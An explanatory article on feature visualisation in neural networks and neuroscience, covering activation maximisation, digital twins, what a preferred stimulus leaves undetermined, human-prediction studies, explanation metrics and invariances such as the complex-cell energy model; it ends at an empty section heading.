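# How units in neural networks combine features, and why the preferred stimulus does not show it

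## Units, features and the search for a preferred stimulus

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit returns one number for each input. Researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned often study its units one at a time, and they commonly describe a unit by showing its preferred stimulus, the input that makes its number largest. Neuroscientists have described cells in the visual system in much the same way since the mid-twentieth century.

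A *unit* is any such part. It may be a single artificial neuron, a channel of a convolutional network (a small filter that the network applies at every position of an image), or a direction in a layer's activations (a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in that layer). A biological neuron is also a unit, with its firing rate as the number.

### A unit as a function of its input

Write x for the input, as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, worked with layers of the form

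h(x) = sigmoid(b + Wx), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

Each row of W holds one unit's weights, b holds the biases, and the sigmoid maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The second layer applies the same procedure to h(x) with its own weights, and each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it. For a unit at any depth, the full computation from pixels to response is a single function f(x), called the unit's *response function*, which assigns a response to every input.

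Without the nonlinear steps, a stack of weighted sums would collapse into one weighted sum, and a unit in the tenth layer would be no harder to describe than a unit in the first. With them, the effect of brightening one pixel can depend on all the other pixels. Take a second-layer unit with weights v, so that f(x) = v·sigmoid(Wx), leaving out the biases. Erhan and colleagues give its gradient, the list of rates at which f changes as each pixel changes:

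∇f(x) = vᵀ diag(s(1 − s)) W, with s = sigmoid(Wx).

The factor s(1 − s) is at most 0.25 and approaches zero when a first-layer unit is almost fully on or off. A pixel that acts only through such a saturated unit has almost no effect on f in that image, though it may have a large effect in another.

Here, a *feature* is a property of the input that an experimenter can vary and to which a unit in the network may respond, such as the angle of a line or the brightness of a patch. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare neuroscience with research on artificial networks, instead use the word for meaningful representations inside the network, such as an edge detector.

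To draw a *tuning curve*, an experimenter varies a feature and plots the response. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* defines it as a neuron's average firing rate plotted against the relevant stimulus parameters. Some papers, such as *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, treat "tuning curve" and "response function" as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish them. The tuning curve is a slice through the response function, with one or perhaps two axes, whereas the input has hundreds.

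People usually label a neuron by the peak of its tuning curve, so one that fires most for vertical lines becomes a "vertical" neuron. At the peak of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so small changes in the stimulus barely change the response. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* cites many studies in which nearby stimuli are easiest to tell apart on the steep flanks of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus makes a large change in the response.

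### From spots of light to ranked images

The search for a unit's best input began with the receptive field. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington introduced the idea to describe the area of skin where a stimulus could trigger a reflex, Hartline applied it to the retina, and Kuffler found that retinal fields have concentric "on" and "off" zones. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) then recorded from 303 cortical cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light on a screen.

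Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of these cells as "simple". For a simple cell, a map made with small spots of light was usually enough to predict the best stimulus. Where the map had a long narrow centre that excited the cell and flanks that inhibited it, the best stationary stimulus was a slit of light just big enough to fill the centre without touching the flanks. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply or abolished it. The other 70 cells were "complex", and their maps did not predict the best stimulus. One such cell gave no response to round spots of any size, and they found the horizontal slit that affected it only by trial and error with many shapes. Such a search can find only stimuli that the experimenter thinks of trying. Physiologists later moved to white noise (random patterns), which characterises a neuron completely, provided that the neuron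 is linear.

Artificial networks make the search much easier, since a researcher can run any number of images through them. The simplest method is to rank a large collection of natural images by the unit's response and look at the highest-ranked ones. Erhan and colleagues saw several problems with this. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and how to combine them, and inspection may not reveal which part of an image drove the response. The method can also find only images that are already in the collection. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, add that top-ranked images do not separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. They also note an advantage of using a dataset, which has examples at every level of response, whereas a synthetic search generally ends in one extreme example.

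### One search, step by step

The alternative is to build the image. Erhan and colleagues called the method *activation maximisation* and stated it as an optimisation problem: with the network's weights fixed, find

x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

The condition on the norm ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values) is there for a reason. If f is a plain weighted sum, doubling the contrast of a good image doubles the response, so without a limit there is no maximum to find. The search itself repeats one update,

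x ← x + η∇f(x),

where η is a small step size. The computation of ∇f(x) is the one that training uses, except that the weights now stay fixed and the image changes.

Suppose a unit takes two pixels as input and computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Fix the norm at 1 and start from x = (1, 0), where f is 3. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so with η = 0.1 the first step leads to (1.3, 0.4). Dividing this point by its norm, 1.36, gives (0.96, 0.29), where f is 4.04. A second step and rescaling give (0.88, 0.48), where f is 4.56. The search converges on (0.6, 0.8), where f is 5. This point is the weight vector (3, 4) scaled to norm 1. The preferred stimulus of any linear unit is likewise proportional to its weight vector.

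In a deeper unit the gradient changes from image to image, so the computer has to calculate it afresh at each step, and the search may end on a local peak. Erhan and colleagues ran it as follows on networks that they had trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images:

1. Fill the image with noise, drawing each pixel at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the unit's activation, for which they took the summed input before the sigmoid, and its gradient with respect to every pixel.
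3. Move the image a small step along the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the training examples.
5. Repeat until the activation hardly increases any more.
6. Do all of this from nine random starts and keep the image with the highest activation.

The search reached roughly the same pattern from most starting points, which surprised the researchers because nothing in the mathematics guarantees a single peak. When they fed each finished image back into the network, it mostly activated the unit it was made for and not the others. But the agreement between starting points depended on using small, simple images. When they moved from patches of 12 × 12 pixels to 20 × 20, the search no longer converged on a single pattern.

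### Keeping the image natural-looking

On modern image classifiers, the bare procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that drives the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything recognisable. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why, but they suspect the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network, because these leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Much of the work after 2009 tried to suppress such noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), for instance, combined several new penalties to get more recognisable pictures.

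Olah and colleagues sort the remedies by how strongly they constrain the image. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step, which removes noise but also discourages legitimate sharp edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. The strongest confine the search to images that can be generated by a second network, which has learned what natural images look like. These give the most realistic pictures, but make it unclear how much of the picture comes from the unit and how much from the second network.

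Their own method uses no learned model. It represents the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and scales those frequencies so that fine detail does not dominate the steps. It runs for 2,560 steps, and at each one it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

The resulting image also depends on which number the search maximises. A classifier ends by converting a score for each class into probabilities that sum to one. A search that maximises the probability of "bee" can succeed by making every other class unlikely, with no bee in the picture. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising the class's score before this conversion.

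In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) follow the same advice, taking 1,000 steps in the frequency description. They test three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches). The "ladybug" unit gave red-and-black spotted patterns in all four networks, though the transformer's images were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi interpret these images by eye, as most work of this kind does.

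*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies the method to a network that predicts human brain scans from video. It treats the average predicted activity of a whole cortical region as the unit, and searches for images that raise that activity relative to the rest of the cortex. For a region known to respond to faces, the images contained eyes, noses and jaw lines. The best-scoring image had a predicted response of 0.339, against 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The comparison rests on one photograph, and both figures are outputs of the model, because the study did not scan people viewing the images.

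### Digital twins

Gradient search needs a function that a computer can differentiate, and no such function is available for a living neuron. An experimenter can show an animal an image and count the neuron's spikes, but cannot compute how the count would change with each pixel. Experimenters can instead train a network, called a *digital twin*, to predict the responses of recorded neurons, and then run the search on the network.

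*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. Experimenters show thousands of natural images to several mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. A convolutional network, the *core*, turns each image into a set of numbers shared by all the neurons. For each neuron, a separate *readout* predicts the firing rate from a weighted sum of those numbers. The model may also receive the animal's eye position and pupil size. Training adjusts the core and readouts together until the predictions match the recordings.

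Mineault and colleagues pooled ten studies and extrapolated how much recording time a twin would need to account for 80 per cent of the explainable variance, the part of a neuron's variation that is not noise. They estimated about 3 hours for the primary visual cortex of macaques, 8 hours for that of mice, and 26 hours for macaque V4, a later visual area. A single session with current probes lasts at most 3 to 4 hours. Mineault and colleagues call their estimates a best case because the test images generally resembled the training images.

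That caveat matters for preferred stimuli because a synthesised image may resemble nothing in the training set. Even so, the twin in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained on natural video, also predicted mouse neurons' responses to noise patterns and still images. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites a series of studies in which experimenters confirmed in living animals that the images a twin had picked out strongly excited the neurons. But the same article lists its reliance on predicted responses as its main limitation. The confirmations concern the most exciting images, and a twin that identifies those correctly could still be wrong about responses to other images.

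A digital twin is useful because it lets researchers run so many experiments. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports screening more than a million images per neuron. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* starts from the preferred stimulus, which neuroscientists call the most exciting input. The researchers kept one part of it, filled the other part with each of 10,000 crops from natural photographs, and computed the neuron's predicted response to every combination.

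For the two-pixel unit, finding the peak determines f completely. The peak is at (0.6, 0.8) and its height is 5. Multiplying the two gives the weights (3, 4), which determine the response to every input. This works only because the unit is linear. For a unit behind several nonlinear layers, the peak's location and height give the response at a single point, and the search shows only that small changes that preserve the input's overall size would not raise it. We still don't know which large changes would leave the response the same, what would suppress the unit, or whether two features together do more than the sum of each alone.

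## What a preferred stimulus leaves undetermined

A claim such as "this unit detects faces" often rests on an image, or a handful of images, that drive the unit strongly. Getting from "this input drives the unit most" to "this is what the unit detects" takes four premises:

1. The search found the true peak of the response function.
2. There is only one peak.
3. The network processes the synthetic image as it processes natural images.
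4. The response falls off with distance from the peak in a known way.

The premises about the peak hold exactly for the linear unit 3x₁ + 4x₂ when inputs have norm 1, and the unit's response to each such input is 5 times the cosine of the angle between that input and the peak. This is not guaranteed for units deep inside a network.

### Finding the peak

Gradient ascent may end on a local peak, so the response it reaches is only a lower bound on the unit's maximum response. It can also get stuck at its starting point. For example, if a unit computes max(0, a + b − 1) from two features a and b, both the response and its gradient are zero wherever a + b is below 1, so a search that starts there never moves.

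The penalties and filters that make images look natural also, by design, pull the search away from the unit's peak activation. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), hand-designed ones may also introduce biases from outside the network.

Bladon and Bent, who searched for images that raise a model's predicted activity in parts of the human brain, faced this trade-off. For the face region, a search in colour reached a score of 0.343 and a search in grey 0.339. The colour image had a fine pink and teal texture over the face, and they judged that this texture raised the prediction for reasons unrelated to faces, so they kept the grey version despite its lower score. When they started the search at low resolution and added detail later, the ratio of the face region's activity to the average of the other regions they studied rose from 3.59 to 13.33.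 The "peak" a search finds therefore depends on which images it may visit and in what order.

The image with the highest activation may not be the easiest to interpret, either. Bladon and Bent ran five searches per region from different random starts and used the image with the highest activation as their main result. For the face region, the clearest face they obtained, with an eye, a brow ridge, a nose and a mouth, had a lower activation. This is weak evidence, since they judged the images by eye and published this face in place of an image from another start. They recommend choosing representative images by inspection rather than by activation. But a researcher who expects faces and picks the most face-like image can no longer use it as evidence that the region responds to faces.

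Agreement between restarts is only weak evidence that there is a single peak, because gradient ascent will usually miss a peak with a narrow base. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work on neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a diverse range of stimuli. It concludes that studying the preferred stimuli of individual neurons is not sufficient, and sometimes misleading. The search can also miss features that produce a weaker response. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the worry that a feature which drives a unit to 70 per cent of its maximum may never appear in an image optimised for the maximum. Searching for a diverse set of images helps with separate peaks, but less with features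 that only ever produce a moderate response.

### How a network processes a synthetic image

If the image synthesised for a "cat" unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs, it should excite roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Inception-V1, an image classifier that many visualisation studies use. It examined units in the last layer because each is known to stand for one of 1,000 classes of object.

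They drew ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each, using the method of Olah and colleagues. They then used a rank correlation to compare the network's responses to pairs of images in each of its 138 layers and sub-layers. The correlation is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled it so that the average score is 1 for two photographs of the same class and 0 for two of different classes.

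In roughly the first two thirds of the network, synthetic images and photographs of the same class scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a synthetic cat as to those for a flower or a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the gap between synthetic images and photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs. One has the same classes as the training set but is harder, and standard classifiers lose 10 to 15 per cent in accuracy on it. The other contains only objects from outside the 1,000 training classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class resembled each other far more than the synthetic images resembled photographs, in all but the last few layers.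 The researchers allow that synthetic images may be much further from the training photographs than either collection is.

The study covers one network, ten classes and one way of making images. It tests last-layer units, whereas researchers mostly use visualisation on hidden units, for which nobody knows the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues say that some difference in the early layers would be harmless, because a synthetic image may have different colours and textures from a photograph and still show the right object. But the difference persists into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects. Passing the check would not establish what a unit responds to either. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a unit that responds only to grass could yield a realistic picture of a cow on grass, and the network would process that picture normally.

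Geirhos and colleagues also demonstrated that people with access to a network can build it so that its visualisations mislead.

### Five units with the same preferred stimulus

Suppose now that the search has found the true peak and that the network processes the image normally. The shape of the response away from the peak is still unknown. Let two features, a and b, each run from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). They might be the amount of an eye and the amount of a snout in an image. Consider five units that combine them in different ways:

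| Unit | Response at (1, 1) | Response at (1, 0) | Response at (0.8, 0.4) | Peak when a² + b² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.71 at (0.71, 0.71) |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.71 at (0.71, 0.71) |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 at (0.71, 0.71) |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1) |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.41 at (0.71, 0.71) |

All five reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so an image with a full eye and a full snout is a preferred stimulus for each of them. A researcher might caption it "detects an eye together with a snout". That caption fits min(a, b) and ab quite well, but it is wrong for max(a, b), which responds just as strongly to a full eye alone. Adding the image that drives each unit least doesn't help tell them apart, because all five also have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0).

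Limiting the size of the input, as Erhan and colleagues did, helps a little. With a² + b² = 1, more of one feature means less of the other. Max(a, b) then peaks when one feature is at full strength and the other is absent, while the other four functions peak at equal amounts of both. Some of those four peaks differ in height, but the average and the minimum have the same peak height and location. In a real network, peak height is little help anyway, because the next layer's weights can compensate for the scale of a unit's response.

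Searching from several starting points would also expose max(a, b), even without the limit. A search that starts at (0.6, 0.3) raises only the larger feature and stops at (1, 0.3), while one that starts at (0.2, 0.5) stops at (0.2, 1). One measurement away from the peak, for instance at (0.8, 0.4), is enough to separate all five units, because each gives a different response there.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their setting, inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and responses also lie between 0 and 1. A visualisation consists of the inputs with the highest and lowest responses, together with those two responses. The reader may use any rule to predict the responses to other inputs from these. One rule is to guess the midpoint of the two responses for every input, which is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. Their first theorem is that, for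 several broad classes of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any rule and any visualisation, some function in the class has that visualisation and makes the rule wrong by at least half the range for some input.

The units max(a, b) and max(0, a + b − 1) illustrate the proof. They agree at (1, 1) and (0, 0), but at (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Any guess of the response at (1, 0) is therefore off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

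What the reader can predict depends on what he or she already knows about the function:

- **Arbitrary functions, neural networks, piecewise affine functions (linear pieces fitted together) and monotonic functions:** no rule guarantees an error below half the range. A second theorem adds that no rule can reliably tell even whether the response to a new input is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. All five example units are monotonic.
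- **Networks that minimise the expected error on some distribution of data:** the same two results hold.
- **Convex functions:** the error that no rule can rule out falls to a quarter of the range, but telling "closer to the maximum" from "closer to the minimum" remains impossible in general.
- **Functions with a known limit on their slope:** the limit helps only if it is low compared with the average slope between the two extreme inputs.
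- **Constant functions, and linear functions of a single number:** the reader can predict every response exactly.

Linear functions of two or more numbers are missing from the last group because each input number there must lie between 0 and 1. Under that limit, a linear unit peaks at a corner, which shows only which weights are positive and which are negative. When the norm is limited instead, as with 3x₁ + 4x₂, the peak shows the proportions of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of x₁ and 1 − x₂, which both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but return 1 and 0 respectively at (1, 1). They note that regularising the search could make such functions predictable again.

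These are worst-case results, which measure the error at the single worst input. A rule could fail by this standard and still be right for most of the images that matter. The result on trained networks is also limited because the data in the proof can be chosen freely, so it doesn't specifically concern networks trained on photographs. However, the counterexamples are very simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn. How often training produces them is an open problem, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

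Top-ranked photographs also leave undetermined how a unit combines features. A network processes such a photograph as a natural image because it is one, but two simple functions can share their five or ten strongest inputs and still differ greatly, even on inputs close to those.

### Whether people can predict a unit from its pictures

The theorems do not rule out good guesses about trained units. People know a good deal about what photographs contain, and might use that knowledge to infer a unit's behavior from its preferred stimulus. Two experiments from Tübingen tested this in 2020 and 2021, both on Inception-V1 with images made by Olah and colleagues' method.

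Borowski and colleagues showed participants nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Each unit was a channel averaged over the whole image. Participants then picked which of two new photographs also activates the unit strongly. One photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible. With synthetic references, the ten participants in the main comparison were right in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials, where guessing gives 50. With photographs as references, intended only as a baseline, they were right in 92 ± 2 per cent and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

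In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 91 per cent accuracy for photographs and 72 per cent for synthetic images. Specialists and lay people did not differ significantly. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and about 65 per cent for synthetic images. Results differed little between units hand-picked as clear examples and units drawn at random.

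Borowski and colleagues argue that a test should measure how units behave on natural inputs, because that is mainly what people want to explain. This is their reply to the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too.

Olah and colleagues had argued that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit's response. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the response changes when part of a photograph is covered. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set participants a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different spot. The square reduced the response as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had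 to pick the copy that activates the unit more.

Each of five groups had fifty crowd workers. Those who saw no reference images were right in 60 ± 3 per cent of trials, and those who saw nine synthetic images were right in 67 ± 4 per cent. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the decisive spot, and they were right in 66 to 67 per cent. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. Simple rules that ignore the unit, such as always picking the copy in which the main object is less covered, reached 63 per cent. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores.

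The harder task also avoids a problem with the easier one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticises tests that show participants weakly activating references next to strongly activating ones. If the weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the two candidates, a participant can reject that candidate without knowing what the unit responds to. The paper proposes a control in which the strongly activating references carry almost no information about the unit. Anyone who still scores above 50 per cent must be relying on something other than an understanding of the unit. The figures of 82 and 92 per cent may partly reflect such strategies, and three of Borowski and colleagues' participants emphasised that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. In the occlusion task, both candidates come from the same photograph, so grouping images by subject doesn't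 help. Synthetic images raised scores on that task by about 7 points compared with having no references.

Both experiments used a visualisation method from 2017, and later methods seem to do better. One of these, MACO, holds the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies fixed during the search. Its developers tested it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) with an occlusion task closely modelled on the one from Tübingen. Each participant completed 57 trials. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of the same work, reports that across 174 participants, those who saw MACO images had significantly higher odds of choosing correctly than those who saw images made by the older method. The study had a group that saw no images but none that saw photographs, so we still don't know whether MACO images help more than photographs,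 the simplest alternative.

In *VITAL* (2025), 58 participants rated how well images matched either a given word or photographs that strongly activate the unit. The new method's images got the two highest ratings about ten times as often as images from competing methods. These ratings measure whether an image is recognisable, but a recognisable image may not help anyone predict how the unit responds to other inputs.

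Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a link between how well people predict a unit's response and the shape of its response function. If a unit is close to linear, its gradient keeps pointing the same way as the image changes. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients. At the start of the search, smaller angles went with better human predictions (a rank correlation of −0.36). The relation was weaker over all 512 steps, and another measure of linearity, the distance of the search path from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, but it fits the theory, because a nearly linear unit's response falls off predictably from its peak.

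### Scoring a written explanation

Many explanations of units are short texts, such as "responds to pets". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 metrics for scoring such explanations, most of them from earlier studies. They suggest that the most common procedure may be to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the text describes them. This measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the text. Like the preferred stimulus, it leaves out everything below the top of the unit's range.

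One example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the first three. Recall, the share of activating pictures that fit a description, is 1 for "pet" but also for "animal", which is too broad. Precision, the share of fitting pictures that activate the unit, is 1 for "pet" but also for "dog", which is too narrow. A third metric, intersection over union, divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit by the number that do at least one of these. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

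Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The missing-labels test takes the correct labels for a unit and deletes a random half, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels, which makes it too broad. The score should drop in both tests. Only five of the metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall failed, as did the difference between a unit's average response with and without the concept. Several well-known studies of language models have used a shortcut, scoring on a sample of the strongest inputs plus some random ones, and this failed too.

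The researchers present the checks as a minimum requirement. A metric that passes them can detect when a description is too broad or too narrow, but labels that record only whether a concept is present cannot show how features combine. When a and b can only be 0 or 1, the units min(a, b), ab and max(0, a + b − 1) give identical responses to all four combinations, so the description "both a and b" would get a perfect score for all three, even though they combine a and b differently.

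### Visualisation as a source of hypotheses

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that visualisation by itself would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration, to suggest hypotheses that other methods can test. They also advise combining it with dataset examples. That advice is sensible, though in the occlusion task the group that saw both kinds of image did no better than the other groups.

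A search can also suggest something nobody would have looked for. When Bladon and Bent targeted a brain region known for its response to motion, they could show the model only still images. All five restarts produced radial or diagonal streaks, like a long-exposure photograph of something moving. This suggests that the model has learned to use signs of motion visible in a single frame. The result doesn't establish whether the model also responds to motion itself, and Bladon and Bent say that only a search over moving images could settle this.

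Three features of the design make these images better evidence than a single picture would be. The same settings produced the images for all seven regions, so the settings alone cannot explain why one region yields streaks and another yields faces. The method also avoided image generators trained on photographs, which might have supplied the faces themselves. Finally, five restarts produced the same kind of image each time for a given region, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the starting noise.

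Better regularisation makes the image more natural, so the network is more likely to process it normally, but the image may be further from the unit's true peak. Some recent methods adjust the text prompt of an image generator, rather than pixels, until the generated image excites the unit. Even with these improvements, finding out how the unit's response falls off around the image requires measuring it on other inputs.

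An easy first check is to feed the finished image back into the model and see what else it activates. Bladon and Bent did this for every region. The image they had optimised for V3, an early visual area, produced a predicted response of 0.179 there and 0.251 in V4, the area they had tested as the next stage. Labelling the image "what V3 responds to" would omit the stronger response that the same model predicts in V4.

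## Input changes that leave the response unchanged

There are far too many possible inputs to test a unit on all of them. One way to choose is to look for inputs that differ greatly from the unit's preferred stimulus but still drive it almost as strongly. These inputs show which properties of the preferred stimulus the unit's strong response does not depend on.

### What counts as an invariance

An *invariance* is a change of the input that is large by some stated measure and leaves the unit's response nearly unchanged. In symbols, the change from x to x′ qualifies if

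d(x, x′) ≥ D and |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

The experimenter has to choose the distance d, the size D at which a change counts as large, and the tolerance ε. Different choices can give different answers for the same unit.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, define invariance more broadly. They call the set of all inputs that give the same response a level set, and count any movement within it as an invariance. If inputs can vary along n dimensions, a level set is usually a surface of n − 1 dimensions, so for images of 784 pixels it usually has 783. Every smooth unit therefore has invariances in this sense, even one that only adds up its pixels, so finding them is expected.

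The linear unit f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ illustrates three cases that are easy to confuse. First, adding (4, −3) to any input leaves the response unchanged, because 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. Second, when inputs are restricted to norm 1, very different inputs can give the same response below the peak of 5. For example, (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96) both give 3, although they are 1.6 apart on a circle of diameter 2. Third, the unit has no invariance near the peak on that circle, because only inputs close to (0.6, 0.8) give a response close to 5.

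Most searches for invariances cover inputs near the peak of a unit's response. When the input moves a short distance u from the peak, a smooth unit's response falls by roughly ku²/2, where the curvature k depends on the direction. If k is a hundred times smaller in one direction than in another, the input can move ten times as far in the first direction for the same drop in response.

Wang and Ponce estimated how much the drop in a unit's response depends on the direction in which the image changes. They used a version of the image classifier ResNet50 that was adversarially trained, meaning it learned to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to mislead it. Starting from the image that produced a unit's strongest response, they searched for the nearest and farthest images that lowered the response to the same level. For 60 units in the second-to-last layer, the farthest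 image was on average only 1.77 times as far away as the nearest, so no direction left the response nearly unchanged. The ratio was much larger in middle layers, where changes in some directions lowered the response sharply and changes in others barely affected it.

Some neuroscientists use a different definition of invariance, under which a neuron's response can change as long as its order of preference among objects stays the same. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* notes that neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, often respond less to an object when it shrinks or moves. But they tend to keep the same ranking of objects from most to least effective.

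### The complex-cell energy model

The complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cat cortex respond to a pattern of the right orientation across a range of positions. The standard mathematical description uses Gabor patches, which are small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edge. The *phase* of a patch is the position of the stripes within it. The *energy model* takes two Gabor patches, g₁ and g₂, with the same orientation and stripe width but with phases a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds up the squares of the two filter outputs:

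f(x) = (g₁·x)² + (g₂·x)².

Let g₁ and g₂ be orthonormal, so that each has norm 1 and their product g₁·g₂ is 0. Now take an input that mixes them:

x = cosθ·g₁ + sinθ·g₂.

Then g₁·x = cosθ and g₂·x = sinθ, so f(x) = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every θ. As θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees, the stripes drift through the patch and return to where they began. All of these inputs have norm 1, and no input of norm 1 gives a higher response, so each is a preferred stimulus, but a single search returns only one of them.

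Gradient ascent produces an image with the same phase as the starting noise. The gradient is ∇f(x) = 2(g₁·x)g₁ + 2(g₂·x)g₂, so a step of size η multiplies both g₁·x and g₂·x by 1 + 2η. Their ratio, which fixes θ, therefore stays the same. Rescaling the image after each step gradually removes everything else. If the final image has a white stripe down the middle, the stripe is white and central because of the starting noise, so the caption "responds to a central white stripe" is misleading.

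Like changing θ, adding any pattern n that is orthogonal to both g₁ and g₂ leaves this unit's response unchanged, however strong the pattern is and whatever the unit's current response. In an image of 784 pixels, these patterns span 782 dimensions. For a linear unit, they span 783, so a complex cell is defined by its tolerance to phase rather than by having such dimensions. That tolerance holds only along circles in the plane of g₁ and g₂. Moving outward in that plane changes the response, since multiplying x by r multiplies f by r², so doubling the contrast quadruples the response.

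In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) use the term *invariant subspace* for the set of inputs that keep a unit's response near its maximum. For the energy model, this set is the circle of phases, which lies in a plane spanned by two eigenvectors of the quadratic function f. In linear algebra, the term instead means a subspace that an operator maps into itself.

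A limit on the image's norm makes it harder to tell invariance to phase from invariance to patterns the unit ignores. If the whole image must have norm 1 and the ignored pattern n has norm s, only 1 − s² of the squared norm is left for the plane of the energy model's two filters, so the highest response is 1 − s². A search that accepts a 15 per cent loss of response can therefore include ignored patterns of norm up to 0.39. For a linear filter g·x, the same tolerance allows a norm of 0.53, and two images that both pass can lie 1.05 apart even though the filter has no tolerance to phase. For the energy model, the distance can reach 2. The variety of a set of images therefore means little without a comparison to the variety that a linear unit would allow.

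Wang and Ponce found another kind of loop in the inferotemporal cortex of a monkey. They used a neuron's firing to guide an image generator until it produced a red-pink round object, then measured the neuron's response to a two-dimensional grid of variations on that image. The images that gave 80 per cent of the maximum response formed a loop around the peak, and the object's colour ran through nearly the whole circle of hues along it. Photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast also made the neuron fire, though less strongly. The colours make this loop informative, since any smooth, isolated peak on a two-dimensional map has such loops around it. Wang and Ponce could not find a simple name for the change along most of the loops they examined.

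### Searching for a varied set of images

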